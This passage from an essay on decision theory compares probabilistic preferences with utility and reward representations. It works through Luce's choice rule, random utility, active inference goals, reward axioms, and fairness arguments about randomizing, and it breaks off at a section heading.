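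People do violate the axiom, especially when a new option closely resembles an old one. Even where it holds, it doesn't establish that probabilities are basic. An agent that maximizes utility plus extreme-value noise also satisfies the axiom, and with three or more options, no other distribution of independent, identically distributed noise produces this result. A reward-first theorist can therefore accept all of Luce's data and say that v results from a utility and some noise.

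### Utility differences from comparisons of probabilities

Luce's rule specifies exactly how probability depends on utility. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) that a much weaker assumption is enough to measure differences in utility. Davidson and Marschak report his result alongside a similar one of their own. Write P(a, b) for the probability of choosing *a* when *a* and *b* are the only options. They seek a utility function such that

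P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

The more often an agent chooses one option over another, the further apart the two are in utility. This would give considerably more information than an ordinal utility function, which only ranks options.

The main requirement is the quadruple condition, which applies to any four options:

If P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d).

Such a utility function requires this because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) can be rearranged as u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). Suppose Alice chooses the first bar over the second 55% of the time and the third over the fourth 52% of the time. Then she must choose the first over the third at least as often as the second over the fourth.

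Debreu proved that the quadruple condition is also sufficient if the options are rich enough and the probabilities vary smoothly:

- If P(b, a) ≤ q ≤ P(c, a), there is some option *d* with P(d, a) exactly equal to *q*.
- P(x, z) depends continuously on P(x, y) and P(y, z).

The resulting utility function is unique apart from its zero point and unit, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but constructing it requires no lotteries. Sums of money may vary finely enough to meet the richness condition, but the bars in a small town do not. For a small set of options, the quadruple condition is necessary but not always sufficient, so researchers have to check whether a system of inequalities has a solution.

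With exactly three options, a utility function exists if and only if choices meet a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If an agent chooses *a* over *b* and *b* over *c* at least half the time, the probability that it chooses *a* over *c* must be at least as high as the larger of those two probabilities. If Alice chooses the first bar over the second 55% of the time and the second over the third 64% of the time, the condition allows any figure of 64% or more for the first over the third, while Luce's rule allows only 69%.

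The method fails when someone always makes the same choice. Nearly everyone picks six cents over five, and thousands of dollars over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so the definition makes the two differences in utility equal, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". They assume every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and suggest that a better definition would exclude the extremes, but they do not work out the axioms this would require.

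I think the trouble goes deeper than the extreme cases.

Using choice frequencies to measure strength of preference has its roots in psychophysics. Gustav Fechner and his successors measured how far apart two sensations were by how often people noticed a difference between them. But how consistently people choose also depends on how easy the options are to compare. Six cents is easy to compare with five, so people can choose consistently between them even if they care little about the result. If Alice picks one bar over another 95% of the time, she may like it far more, or she may find the two very easy to compare.

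Davidson and Marschak also connect this kind of utility to the kind that von Neumann and Morgenstern measured with lotteries. If a subject treats an event as equally likely to happen or not, a wager on it should have a utility halfway between those of its two prizes. The subject should then choose the better prize over the wager as often as the wager over the worse prize. If Alice's choices follow the softmax rule, she should choose the better bar over a coin flip between the two bars about 52.5% of the time, and the coin flip over the worse bar equally often. If she likes to mix, she would fail this test, because she would choose the coin flip over either bar more than half the time.

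Economists who hold that choices reveal only a ranking have reason to resist these results. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) examine this conflict through the work of the philosopher Patrick Suppes, whose axioms Davidson and Marschak used in their proof. Baccelli and Mongin cautiously defend the idea that a utility with meaningful differences could be based on choice, but the advances they single out as valuable concern choice under certainty, not choice probabilities.

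### Learning preferences without a utility

Luce and Debreu both end up with a utility scale, but Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, try to do without one. They object that most models of learning treat an option's value as a signal already present in the environment, and so assume what they ought to explain. In their model, people use a record of their past choices to learn what to choose.

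Each memory in this record consists of a context, the options available and whether the person found an option acceptable. Acceptable doesn't mean best. Someone may have taken an option because it was closest to hand or because a friend asked them to, and for the model it matters only that they took it. Faced with a new menu *o*, the person estimates how likely each option *x* is to be acceptable:

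desirability(x) = Σ p(r | x, c) · p(x | c) · p(c | o) / Σ p(x | c) · p(c | o)

The sums run over the remembered contexts *c*. The term p(r | x, c) is how often *x* was acceptable in that context, p(x | c) is how often it was available, and p(c | o) is the probability that the new menu reminds the person of that context. The more options a remembered menu shares with the new one, the more likely the person is to recall it.

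Suppose Alice remembers evenings when the first and second bars were open, and she found the first acceptable 55% of the time and the second 45%. She also remembers evenings when the choice was between the second bar and a dreary third one, and she found the second acceptable on 90% of those. Tonight the first and second bars are open. This matches the first set of memories better, so suppose that set has a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Assume also that each bar is equally available in every context where it appears. The first bar has a desirability of 0.55, since it appears in only one set of memories. The second bar's desirability is 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.585, which is higher because it also reflects the evenings when the alternative was the third bar. Alice therefore goes to the second bar, even though she has usually preferred the first on evenings like this one.

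Srivastava and Schrater report that effects of this kind can explain all the major known ways that context changes people's choices. They also describe what conditions a person's history must meet for an ordinary ranking to summarize it adequately.

Their model is further from the probability-first view than it looks. They write that relative desirability can be interpreted as the probability of choosing an option from a set, but their decision rule has the person take the most desirable option. With the memories above, Alice would go to the second bar with probability 1. Her choices would vary only as her memories and the menus changed, which is closer to changing taste than to a basic preference for 55%.

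A critic could also say that the model still has a reward, just a smaller one. If we count an acceptable outcome as 1 and an unacceptable one as 0, desirability is an estimate of the average, and the person maximizes it. Srivastava and Schrater can reply that their 1s and 0s record choices, not amounts of pleasure. That is a real difference in what the model assumes about the mind, but it creates a problem for anyone using the model to find out what is good for Alice. If she went to the second bar for years because it was next to her office, the model would treat it as desirable to her.

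### Goals as target distributions

Active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, gives probabilities a different job. An active inference agent has a preference distribution, P\*, over the states it might be in or the observations it might receive. States with a high probability under P\* are the ones it is trying to reach. For each course of action, the agent predicts a distribution Q over future states, and it favours courses of action whose Q is close to P\*. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

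KL(Q‖P\*) = Σ Q(s) · ln[Q(s) / P\*(s)]

The theory calls this term the risk. Agents also weigh other terms, which favour actions that reduce their uncertainty about the world.

Treating P\* as a target distribution is different from treating ln P\*(s) as the reward for state *s*. For example, suppose Alice's target is 55% for the first bar and 45% for the second, and that she fully controls where she goes. Let *x* be the proportion of evenings she spends at the first bar.

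If she maximizes the expected value of ln P\*, she maximizes x·ln 0.55 + (1 − x)·ln 0.45. This is a straight line in *x* with slope ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The slope is positive, so she does best at x = 1 and goes to the first bar every evening.

If she minimizes the divergence, her objective is x·ln(x/0.55) + (1 − x)·ln[(1 − x)/0.45]. Its slope is now ln[x/(1 − x)] − ln(0.55/0.45), which is zero only at x = 0.55, so she matches the target exactly.

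| Evenings at the first bar | Expected ln P\* (higher is better) | Divergence from P\* (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | −0.70 | 0.005 |
| 55% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 100% | −0.60 | 0.60 |

The two objectives differ by a single term, the entropy of Q, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

−KL(Q‖P\*) = expected ln P\* + entropy of Q

So an agent that matches a target also maximizes a reward of ln P\* plus a bonus for variety. Reducing the weight on the bonus makes it behave more like a pure reward maximizer. At a tenth of the weight, Alice goes to the first bar 88% of the time, as a softmax agent with the same utilities does at β = 10. Like Tolpin and Dobkin's translation, this one doesn't settle which representation is basic, but it shows that a list of preferred probabilities doesn't fully describe a goal. A designer who gives an agent a target of 55/45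 must also specify whether the agent should match it or treat it as a score to maximize.

The result also depends on what the agent compares. In the calculation above, Alice evaluates a whole mixture of evenings. If she instead evaluates single trips with a certain destination, Q has no entropy and the divergence is −ln P\*, which is 0.60 for the first bar and 0.80 for the second, so she prefers the first. Active inference agents usually convert such scores back into probabilities with a softmax, which gives 55% and 45% again. They match the target if they draw their action at random from these probabilities, but not if they take the most probable action.

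### Soft and hard goals in a grid world

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested how the form of P\* affects behaviour. Their agents had to travel from the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid to the bottom right. The agents could see where they were but had to learn where each action led. A hard goal put almost all of P\*'s probability on one square, while a soft goal spread it over several squares according to their distance from the goal. In a technique called goal shaping, some agents also had a different P\* for each step, which marked out a route. The researchers trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes of five steps. Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, six lead to the goal.

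| | Soft goal | Hard goal |
|---|---|---|
| With goal shaping | Below 100% success in several episodes, even after the main learning phase | 100% success from episode 8 onwards |
| Without goal shaping | Goal reached 15% of the time | Goal reached 14.2% of the time |

The percentages in the bottom row appear to be shares of all time steps. An agent needs four moves to reach the goal, so it can spend at most 20% of its steps there, and 15% would mean success in about three quarters of episodes. This fits the finding that, after a sharp drop around episode 50, at least 60% of the unshaped agents succeeded in most episodes. The gap between soft and hard goals is small and comes from only ten agents of each kind, so it is weak evidence that soft goals are better.

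The agents' failures come from the entropy term. Torresan and colleagues found that unshaped agents gave good risk scores to sequences of moves that they had rarely tried and that did not lead to the goal. An agent that hasn't learned where a sequence leads predicts a flat distribution, which is closer to a sharply peaked target than a distribution with its peak in the wrong place.

A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose P\* is 0.92 for the goal and 0.01 for each of the other eight squares. A known route passes through three wrong squares before reaching the goal. The divergence is 4.61 at each wrong square and 0.08 at the goal, for a total of 13.9. On an unknown route of the same length, suppose the agent predicts all nine squares with equal probability at every step. The divergence is then 1.91 per step, or 7.6 in total, so the agent prefers the unknown route.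 If it scored the routes by expected ln P\* alone, the unknown route would score −16.4 and the known one −13.9, so it would take the known one. In the experiment, other terms partly offset this preference for the unknown. One benefit of the preference was that the unshaped agents eventually discovered all six routes.

At each step, the agents added up the probabilities of all the sequences that began with a given move and took the move with the highest total, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents match a target distribution. Torresan and colleagues consider active inference closer to reinforcement learning than some of its advocates do. They argue that specifying P\* amounts to designing a reward function, with soft goals corresponding to frequent rewards and hard goals to rare ones. They also cite a 2023 proof by Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues that, with a suitable planning method,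 minimizing expected free energy (the risk and information terms together) implies maximizing reward in finite-length tasks.

### Frequencies, scales and targets

"Probabilistic preference" can therefore mean a record of how often an agent chooses an option, a scale that a theorist infers from that record, or a distribution of outcomes that the agent is trying to bring about. All three can be summarized as 55/45 for Alice and her two bars, but they lead to different predictions once she loses some control over which bar she ends up in.

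Suppose she has to take a taxi, and the driver goes to the wrong bar on 40% of trips. We can't predict her request directly from her record, because she has never chosen between unreliable taxi rides. If we use the scale to value each ride at its expected utility and apply the softmax rule, the utility gap between the two requests shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04, and she asks for the first bar 51% of the time. If 55/45 is a target for where she spends her evenings, she has to compensate for the driver's errors, so she asks for the first bar 75% of the time (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55). If Alice maximizes expected utility, she asks for the first bar every time.

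Tolpin and Dobkin's conjecture covers more than one of these. Alice's *p* is a choice probability, the rewards they derive from it are a scale, and the distribution over desired next states they propose for longer tasks is a target. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. Bob's breakfasts may show that a person can be content to have eggs on 60% of mornings, but the example gives no reason to think that he aims for 60%, or that he would change his orders to keep that rate if a café kept bringing him the wrong dish.

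## The case for a single utility or reward behind variable choice

An agent that maximizes expected utility chooses deterministically, which Tolpin and Dobkin describe as well known and easy to prove. They see this as a reason to stop using rewards to describe people whose choices vary. Defenders of the reward-first view accept this but look for another explanation for Alice's 55%, such as noise, hidden information or changing taste.

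### Why a mixture never beats its best part

Suppose the first bar has utility u₁, the second has utility u₂, and u₁ is at least as large as u₂. A mixture that sends Alice to the first bar with probability α has an expected utility of

αu₁ + (1 − α)u₂ = u₁ − (1 − α)(u₁ − u₂)

The amount subtracted on the right is never negative, so the mixture is never better than the first bar alone. If the gap is 0.20 and Alice goes to the first bar on only 55% of evenings, she loses 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09 per evening on average.

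The result also follows from the independence axiom, without any numbers. Suppose Alice finds the first bar at least as good as the second. By independence, she must also find a coin flip that gives her the first bar either way at least as good as a coin flip between the two bars. The former is the same as simply getting the first bar, so she must find the first bar at least as good as the coin flip between the two. Anyone who thinks the coin flip can be strictly better has to reject independence, as some decision theorists do, or describe the outcomes differently.

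The argument extends to a Markov decision process in which the agent always observes the current state. Let V(s′) be the best expected total reward from state s′ onwards. Taking action *a* in state *s* is then worth

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. At the last step nothing follows, so an agent that chooses at random earns the average of its actions' rewards, and the best single action does at least as well. One step earlier, a random choice is worth the average of the actions' Q values, so again some single action does at least as well. Working back to the start gives a deterministic policy that no random policy can beat. In endless tasks, where later rewards usually count for less, the best achievable value satisfies V(s) = max Q(s, a), and an agent achieves it by taking a maximizing action in every state.

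An agent that can't observe the state may do better by randomizing. For example, a robot with no memory might have to find a goal in the middle of a corridor of identical-looking rooms. If it always goes left, it never reaches the goal from the left half, and if it always goes right, it never reaches it from the right half. If it flips a coin in each room, it gets there eventually. Randomizing can also help an agent that is still learning or that faces an opponent who can predict it, but none of these reasons applies to Bob's breakfast.

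### Which preferences a reward can express

So far we have assumed that the agent has a reward function. Bowling and colleagues worked out what conditions an agent's preferences must meet for one to exist. They define a history as a sequence of observations and actions, and assume that a goal is a preference relation over probability distributions of histories. The goal doesn't depend on the environment, which only determines which histories are possible. An agent prefers one policy to another if, from some point onwards, it always prefers the distribution of histories that the first policy produces.

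If these preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, there is a utility u(h) for every history *h*, and a reward follows at once. The reward for a new step *t* is the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Added up over a whole history, these rewards give its utility. But an agent might need to remember everything that had ever happened to calculate them. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and for this Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that

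u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

for any step *t* and any two histories A and B, where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues express the condition as indifference between two lotteries over histories, so it doesn't presuppose any numbers.

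They proved that preferences meet all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward *r* and a discount factor γ with

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

The main step of the proof is to set the utility of the empty history to 0, let r(t) be the utility of the single step *t*, and let B in the fifth axiom be the empty history. The equation then follows directly. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs the reward from the preferences, and a version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

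Rewards represent an existing preference ranking, as utilities do in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the expressions of a language and preferences to their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they give the same preferences. So a reward-first theorist only has to believe that Alice has a ranking of the right kind, not that she has numbers in her head.

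How plausible is such a ranking? People have disputed every one of the axioms.

- Transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Someone who can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups may be indifferent between each pair and still prefer the first cup to the last. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump: a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay 10 cents for each swap and end up with her original stamp and less money. This assumes that she will keep paying whatever she has already spent.
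- Continuity. Suppose the designer of an autonomous taxi wants safety to have absolute priority over punctuality. No gain in punctuality, however likely, could then make up for even a tiny chance of an accident, and there is no break-even point. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a framework for goals of this kind, which need more than one number.
- Independence. Suppose the first bar costs $30 an evening and the second $10, and Alice wants the best evenings she can get while spending no more than $20 on average. Always going to the first bar breaks her budget, so she ranks it below the second. But a coin flip between them costs exactly $20 on average and gives better evenings than the second bar alone, so she prefers it to both. Bowling and colleagues use a different example to show that goals with a limit of this kind can violate both independence and continuity.
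- Temporal γ-indifference. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and can then choose another 0 or 1. If it always takes the 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it takes the opposite of what it received first, its total is always 1. An agent that subtracts more than twice the variance from the average prefers the second plan, but it has to remember the first reward to carry it out. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the fifth axiom and solve it by including the first reward in the state. (A penalty on variance also conflicts with independence in general, because the variance of a mixture isn't the average of the variances of its parts.)

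Completeness is the axiom that matters most for Alice, and the last part of this section deals with it.

Bowling and colleagues don't think irrational human behaviour refutes the reward hypothesis, because having a goal is different from pursuing it well. This is a fair defence, but it also means that the theorem, which shows what a reward-first theorist is committed to, gives no evidence that people's goals meet the axioms.

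### How a ranking can produce variable choices

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people compare things with some noise. In his model, the value that an option seems to have varies from moment to moment around a fixed average, following a normal distribution, and the person picks whichever option seems better at that moment. If the averages are μ₁ and μ₂, then

P(first) = Φ[(μ₁ − μ₂)/σ], with σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

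Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each option's value varies, and ρ is the correlation between them. The lecture slides *Random Utility Models* compare two pairs of options, with average values that differ by 1 within each pair. The person picks the better option 69% of the time when σ is 2 and 98% of the time when σ is 1/2.

Correlation between the options' values helps explain why people can so consistently choose six cents over five. Suppose each option's value has a standard deviation of about 1.41. If the values vary independently, the standard deviation of their difference, σ, is 2. If their correlation is 0.94, most of the noise affects both values equally and cancels out, so σ falls to about 1/2. People can therefore choose much more consistently in one pair than in another, even when their preference is equally strong in both.

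Economists generalized this idea into random utility, in which the agent draws a whole utility function from a distribution at each choice and then maximizes it. Jacob Marschak brought the model into economics around 1960, and Daniel McFadden developed it into a practical tool in the 1970s. *Random Utility* (Strzalecki, 2025) presents it as a way to explain why observed choices are random in experiments on both perception and economic choice.

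The probability of choosing an option is then the probability of drawing a utility function that ranks it first on the menu. Suppose Alice divides 100 evenings among three bars 44, 36 and 20, as before. If the third bar closes, she spends each of its 20 evenings at whichever of the other two she ranks second that night. The first bar's share could therefore be anything from 44% to 64%, whereas Luce's rule allows only 55%. Random utility is much less restrictive than Luce's rule, but it still implies that closing the third bar can't reduce Alice's visits to the first.

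Random utility comes in two versions, and they support the reward-first view to different degrees. If the variation is noise around fixed averages, Alice has one ranking and sometimes misjudges it. If her tastes change, her ranking differs from evening to evening, and only the probability distribution over rankings stays the same. A critic could say that this makes probability basic. The reward-first theorist can reply that one bar is still best for Alice on any given evening, and that a friend who knew her mood could tell her which.

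### Random expected utility

When the options are lotteries, one can require every utility function that the agent might draw to be an expected utility. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, proved exactly which choice probabilities this allows. An agent's choices fit the model if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Monotone: adding a lottery to the menu never makes the agent more likely to choose one that was already there.
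- Linear: choice probabilities meet a version of the independence axiom, so they stay the same if we mix every lottery on the menu with the same further lottery in the same proportion.
- Extreme: the agent never chooses a lottery that is itself a mixture of others on the menu.
- Mixture continuous: choice probabilities change smoothly as the proportions in such mixtures change.

The third condition extends the linearity argument to variable choice. Suppose Alice can choose the first bar, the second bar or a coin flip between them. Her choice may vary from evening to evening, but on any given evening at least one of the bars is as good to her as the coin flip, so leaving aside exact ties, she never picks the coin flip. An agent that randomizes deliberately might pick it every time. The two agents can look the same when only the two bars are on offer, so adding the coin flip to the menu can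 help an experimenter tell them apart.

The softmax rule fails two of these conditions when we apply it to expected utilities. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.20 between the bars, a softmax agent offered both bars and a coin flip between them picks the first bar 37% of the time, the coin flip 33% and the second bar 30%. If we mix each bar half and half with an evening at home, the gap falls to 0.10 and the agent picks the better mixture 52.5% of the time, compared with 55% when it chooses between the bars themselves. Someone who believes that Alice maximizes a varying expected utility therefore has a reason not to use the softmax rule for lotteries, even though it fits her choices between the two bars.

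### Bob's breakfasts without chance

Choices can also vary because of a state that an observer hasn't recorded. Bob, for example, eats eggs on about 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest. Tolpin and Dobkin's objection that rewards would have him eat eggs every day holds only if the reward depends on today's breakfast alone.

Suppose instead that Bob gets a reward of 3 for a breakfast he isn't tired of and 0 for one he is tired of. He tires of eggs after three mornings in a row and of porridge after two, and he recovers as soon as he has something else. Changing from one to the other is a small nuisance (he has to get out a different pan), so on those mornings he loses 1. A run of eggs then earns 2, 3 and 3 on the first three mornings and nothing after that, and a run of porridge earns 2 and 3. These are the averages for some patterns that he could repeat:

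| Repeated pattern | Total reward | Average per morning | Share of eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 eggs, 1 porridge | 4 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 2 eggs, 1 porridge | 7 | 2.33 | 67% |
| 2 eggs, 2 porridge | 10 | 2.50 | 50% |
| 3 eggs, 1 porridge | 10 | 2.50 | 75% |
| 3 eggs, 2 porridge | 13 | 2.60 | 60% |
| 4 eggs, 2 porridge | 13 | 2.17 | 67% |

The best pattern is three mornings of eggs followed by two of porridge. Bob's varied breakfasts are optimal, as Tolpin and Dobkin say, and he has eggs 60% of the time without choosing at random. If he instead chose at random each morning with a 60% chance of eggs, he would get an average reward of only about 1.94, because he would sometimes repeat a meal too often or switch too soon. Two people with the same choice probability can therefore get very different results under the same reward function.

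This reward violates temporal γ-indifference if a step records only the day's meal, because three mornings of eggs can change which breakfast Bob wants next. If the state also includes what he ate yesterday and how many days in a row he has eaten it, the reward is Markov and the argument for deterministic policies applies. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives general axioms under which preferences over whole histories can be written step by step, and uses them as the basis for replacing the history with a smaller state.

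Tolpin and Dobkin could object that they stipulated that Bob's breakfasts are random. A cycle is easy to distinguish from independent random choices, because anyone who knows the last three breakfasts can predict the next. Psychologists have looked for such patterns in people's choices. If Bob's breakfasts are independent from day to day, this reward is wrong, and a reward-first theorist has to explain the variation by noise or changing taste.

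Letting rewards depend on history also carries a risk. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that if a utility function can depend on history without restriction, there is always one that gives 1 to exactly what the person did and 0 to everything else. Because such a function can be built for any behaviour, it doesn't explain why the person behaved as they did. The breakfast reward is better because it depends on only two facts about the past and makes predictions that could fail. For example, if Bob ran out of porridge for a week, he should enjoy his eggs less each morning after the third.

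### Calling a choice a mistake

A utility function gives a standard for judging choices. If the first bar is better for Alice and she goes to the second because she turned left out of habit, she has made a mistake. A record of her choices includes that visit but doesn't distinguish it from the others. If her 45% chance of going to the second bar is simply part of her preference, the record gives us no basis for calling any of those visits a mistake.

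Tolpin and Dobkin's complaint about "approximately optimal" behaviour suggests the objection that the reward-first theorist added the noise term only to save the ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that makes this problem worse. Even if we prefer simple explanations, we can't rule out the hypothesis that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. Under the softmax rule, for example, choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the utilities, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. Alice's 55% therefore fits an agent that likes the first bar better by 0.20 and chooses at β = 1 just as well as one that likes the second bar better by 0.20 and chooses at β = −1.

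So one can't establish from choice frequencies alone that a choice was a mistake, but there is often other evidence. Alice may regret the evening, say she meant to go to the other bar, or make the error less often when she has time to think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend treating people as making good use of limited time and attention, which gives more weight to choices made after longer thought. They also argue that random noise is a poor model of human error, because people make systematic mistakes such as misjudging small probabilities.

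The probability-first view can also account for some mistakes. It defines preferences as choices under clairvoyance, so it can attribute Alice's choice of the wrong bar to false information about Bob. The wrong turn is harder for it to explain as a mistake, because someone who knows exactly where Bob is can still turn left out of habit. The reward-first view has an advantage here, provided its defenders have evidence about the error that is independent of the choice frequencies they want to explain.

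### Separating what someone wants from what they believe

Expected utility theory describes wants with utilities and beliefs with probabilities, so either can change without the other. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, one advantage of this separation is that a designer can specify a reward without knowing how the environment works.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a learning program can mistake a person's false belief for a preference. A person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and compares two short clips of its movements. In clip A it moves to the left edge of a grid, and in clip B it takes a path with twice the penalty. The person chooses A because they believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, but the left edge is a dead end. If the program has an accurate model of the grid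 and assumes that the person does too, it will infer that the person likes the left edge for its own sake.

Marklund and Van Roy solve this problem by scoring each clip as the sum of the rewards it contains and V, the total reward that the person expects afterwards. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the treasure gives 10. If the person expects 9 from the left edge and 7 from the end of clip B, the clips score −1 + 9 = 8 and −2 + 7 = 5, so the person prefers A. The false belief affects only V, while the reward still represents the wish to reach the treasure quickly. Marklund and Van Roy proved that, under two axioms, if a reward and V together fit the person's preferences between clips, then the reward correctly expresses the person's goals, even if the person's beliefs are wrong.

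One of those axioms, however, is that a reward function expresses the person's goals. The theorem shows how to recover a reward if there is one, so it can't be used to argue that there is one. Tolpin and Dobkin's formula also separates wants from beliefs, with *m* for Alice's wish to meet Bob and *q* for her belief about where he will be. The argument therefore works against treating observed choice frequencies as preferences, but Tolpin and Dobkin don't do that. Their method relies on choices under clairvoyance, though, which are harder to observe. For example, a chess player often takes the opponent's queen because it helps him win. To find out by their method whether he cares about the queen itself, we would have to tell him how each game was going to end.

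### Choosing among new options

Utilities are compact, since ten bars have only 10 utilities but form 45 pairs and 1,013 menus of two or more, each with its own choice probabilities. With expected utility, the same ten numbers also rank every lottery over the bars. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize utility functions on many other grounds, accept that a list of comparisons, or a distribution over them, would take up a lot of space and give little or no guidance in a new situation.

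In a related argument, Abel and Ho say that a goal can combine with new information, which a stored pattern of behaviour can't, and that goals combine with each other better than behaviours do. Psychologists test whether a rat has a goal by moving the water in a maze. If the rat soon stops going to the old location, it was seeking water, and if it keeps going, it was following a habit. To show how goals combine with each other, Abel and Ho describe a rat that could want a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, or the big piece and a small pink one. The best path for each goal detours to the small piece. Averaging the two paths could send the rat straight to the big piece, missing both small ones, whereas a rat that wanted all three would plan a route to collect them.

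Tolpin and Dobkin don't average behaviours, so this objection doesn't apply to their method. Suppose Alice has *p* = 0.55 and *m* = 0.9, and Bob starts going to the first bar only 20% of the time. By their formula her log-odds become 0.20 − 0.6 × 2.20 = −1.12, and she goes to the first bar on about 25% of evenings instead of 60%. Her behaviour adapts to new information although we haven't specified a reward. A reward-first theorist will answer, correctly, that the log-odds of *m* play the same role here as a reward. The two descriptions are equally compact because each can be calculated from the other.

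Neither helps with a bar that Alice has never seen, unless her preferences depend on features such as price, loudness and distance. McFadden and his colleagues used models of this kind to forecast how many commuters would use the new BART railway around San Francisco before it opened. They estimated how much travel time and cost mattered to people from the trips they already made, then calculated the utility of the new trains. The forecast needed both a utility that depended on features and a distribution for the random noise. It supports using utilities as a tool, whether choice probabilities or utilities are basic.

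### If there is no complete ranking

All three arguments assume that Alice has a ranking to find, but she may not have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways preferences can be incomplete. Someone may have a ranking they would discover by thinking or learning more. There may be several rankings they could equally well settle on. Or the options may differ in ways they can't weigh against each other, as when someone can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

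Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a rich one without political freedom. They call the pair a preferential gap if neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. They cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values.

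A reward-first theorist can accept the first kind of incompleteness, because the ranking still exists and can be found. The other two are more damaging to the reward-first view. If Alice has no ranking of a lively evening and a quiet one, it makes no sense to describe her choices as a ranking plus noise, and no visit to either bar is a mistake. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that much of expected utility theory still holds without completeness, but a single utility no longer settles every choice.

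Incomplete preferences don't establish the probability-first view, though. An observer can't tell from a choice probability of 55% whether Alice slightly prefers the first bar, is indifferent or can't compare the two. Tolpin and Dobkin's formula turns any such probability into a definite reward gap, so it can't represent a preferential gap any better than a utility function can. To detect one, an observer would have to change the offer. If Alice is indifferent, a free drink at the second bar should get her to go there every time, but if she finds the bars hard to compare, she may go on dividing her evenings 55 to 45 despite the drink.

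## Whether a rational agent can prefer to randomize

An agent that accepts the independence axiom gains nothing by tossing a coin between two options. Anyone who thinks an agent with stable preferences can prefer to randomize therefore has to reject the axiom or restrict it to some kinds of chance. In 1985 the economist Mark Machina rejected it. He pointed out that some agents have convex preferences over lotteries, which means, roughly, that they like to mix options they find equally good. Such an agent ought to vary its choices. If Alice is like this, she has a complete ranking that never changes, with a mixture of the two bars at the top.

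### One treat and two children

The standard example is a parent with one indivisible treat and two children she loves equally. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them, because the toss gives each child the same chance. Peter Diamond raised a case of this kind in 1967, and Machina returned to it in 1989.

The parent violates independence, since she ranks the coin toss above both of its possible results. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2011) shows that fairness can conflict with independence even without exact indifference. Suppose I would rather have $8 and leave you $5 than have us get $7 each. If a coin toss gives me $1,000 and you nothing on heads, I might well want us to get $7 each on tails, to make up for your bad luck on heads. The heads result is the same either way, so under independence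 it shouldn't affect how I rank the results for tails. Fudenberg and Levine find that five leading economic models of fairness can't represent this concern when extended to lotteries by expected utility.

A defender of independence can reply by describing the outcomes more fully. "The elder child gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the elder child gets the treat because her mother picked her". If the first has utility 1 and the second 0.9, and the same holds for the younger child, the mother maximizes expected utility by tossing the coin.

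This reply has two problems. First, if an outcome can include how the agent arrived at it, a theorist can make almost any behaviour consistent with expected utility, much as a utility function over whole histories can fit anything. Second, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the parent to rank every lottery over the outcomes, including one that gives "the elder child gets the treat after a fair toss" for certain. No such lottery exists, because in a fair toss the younger child might have won.

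Even so, the redescription seems reasonable here, because children do care how their parents decide and will complain about it. The two sides also agree on what the parent should do, so the dispute is mostly about how to write her preferences down.

However, the example gives little support to Tolpin and Dobkin. The parent tosses a coin because two people have equal claims to the treat. Bob's choice between eggs and porridge involves no competing claims, so fairness gives him no reason to vary his breakfast.

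### Caution about one's own tastes

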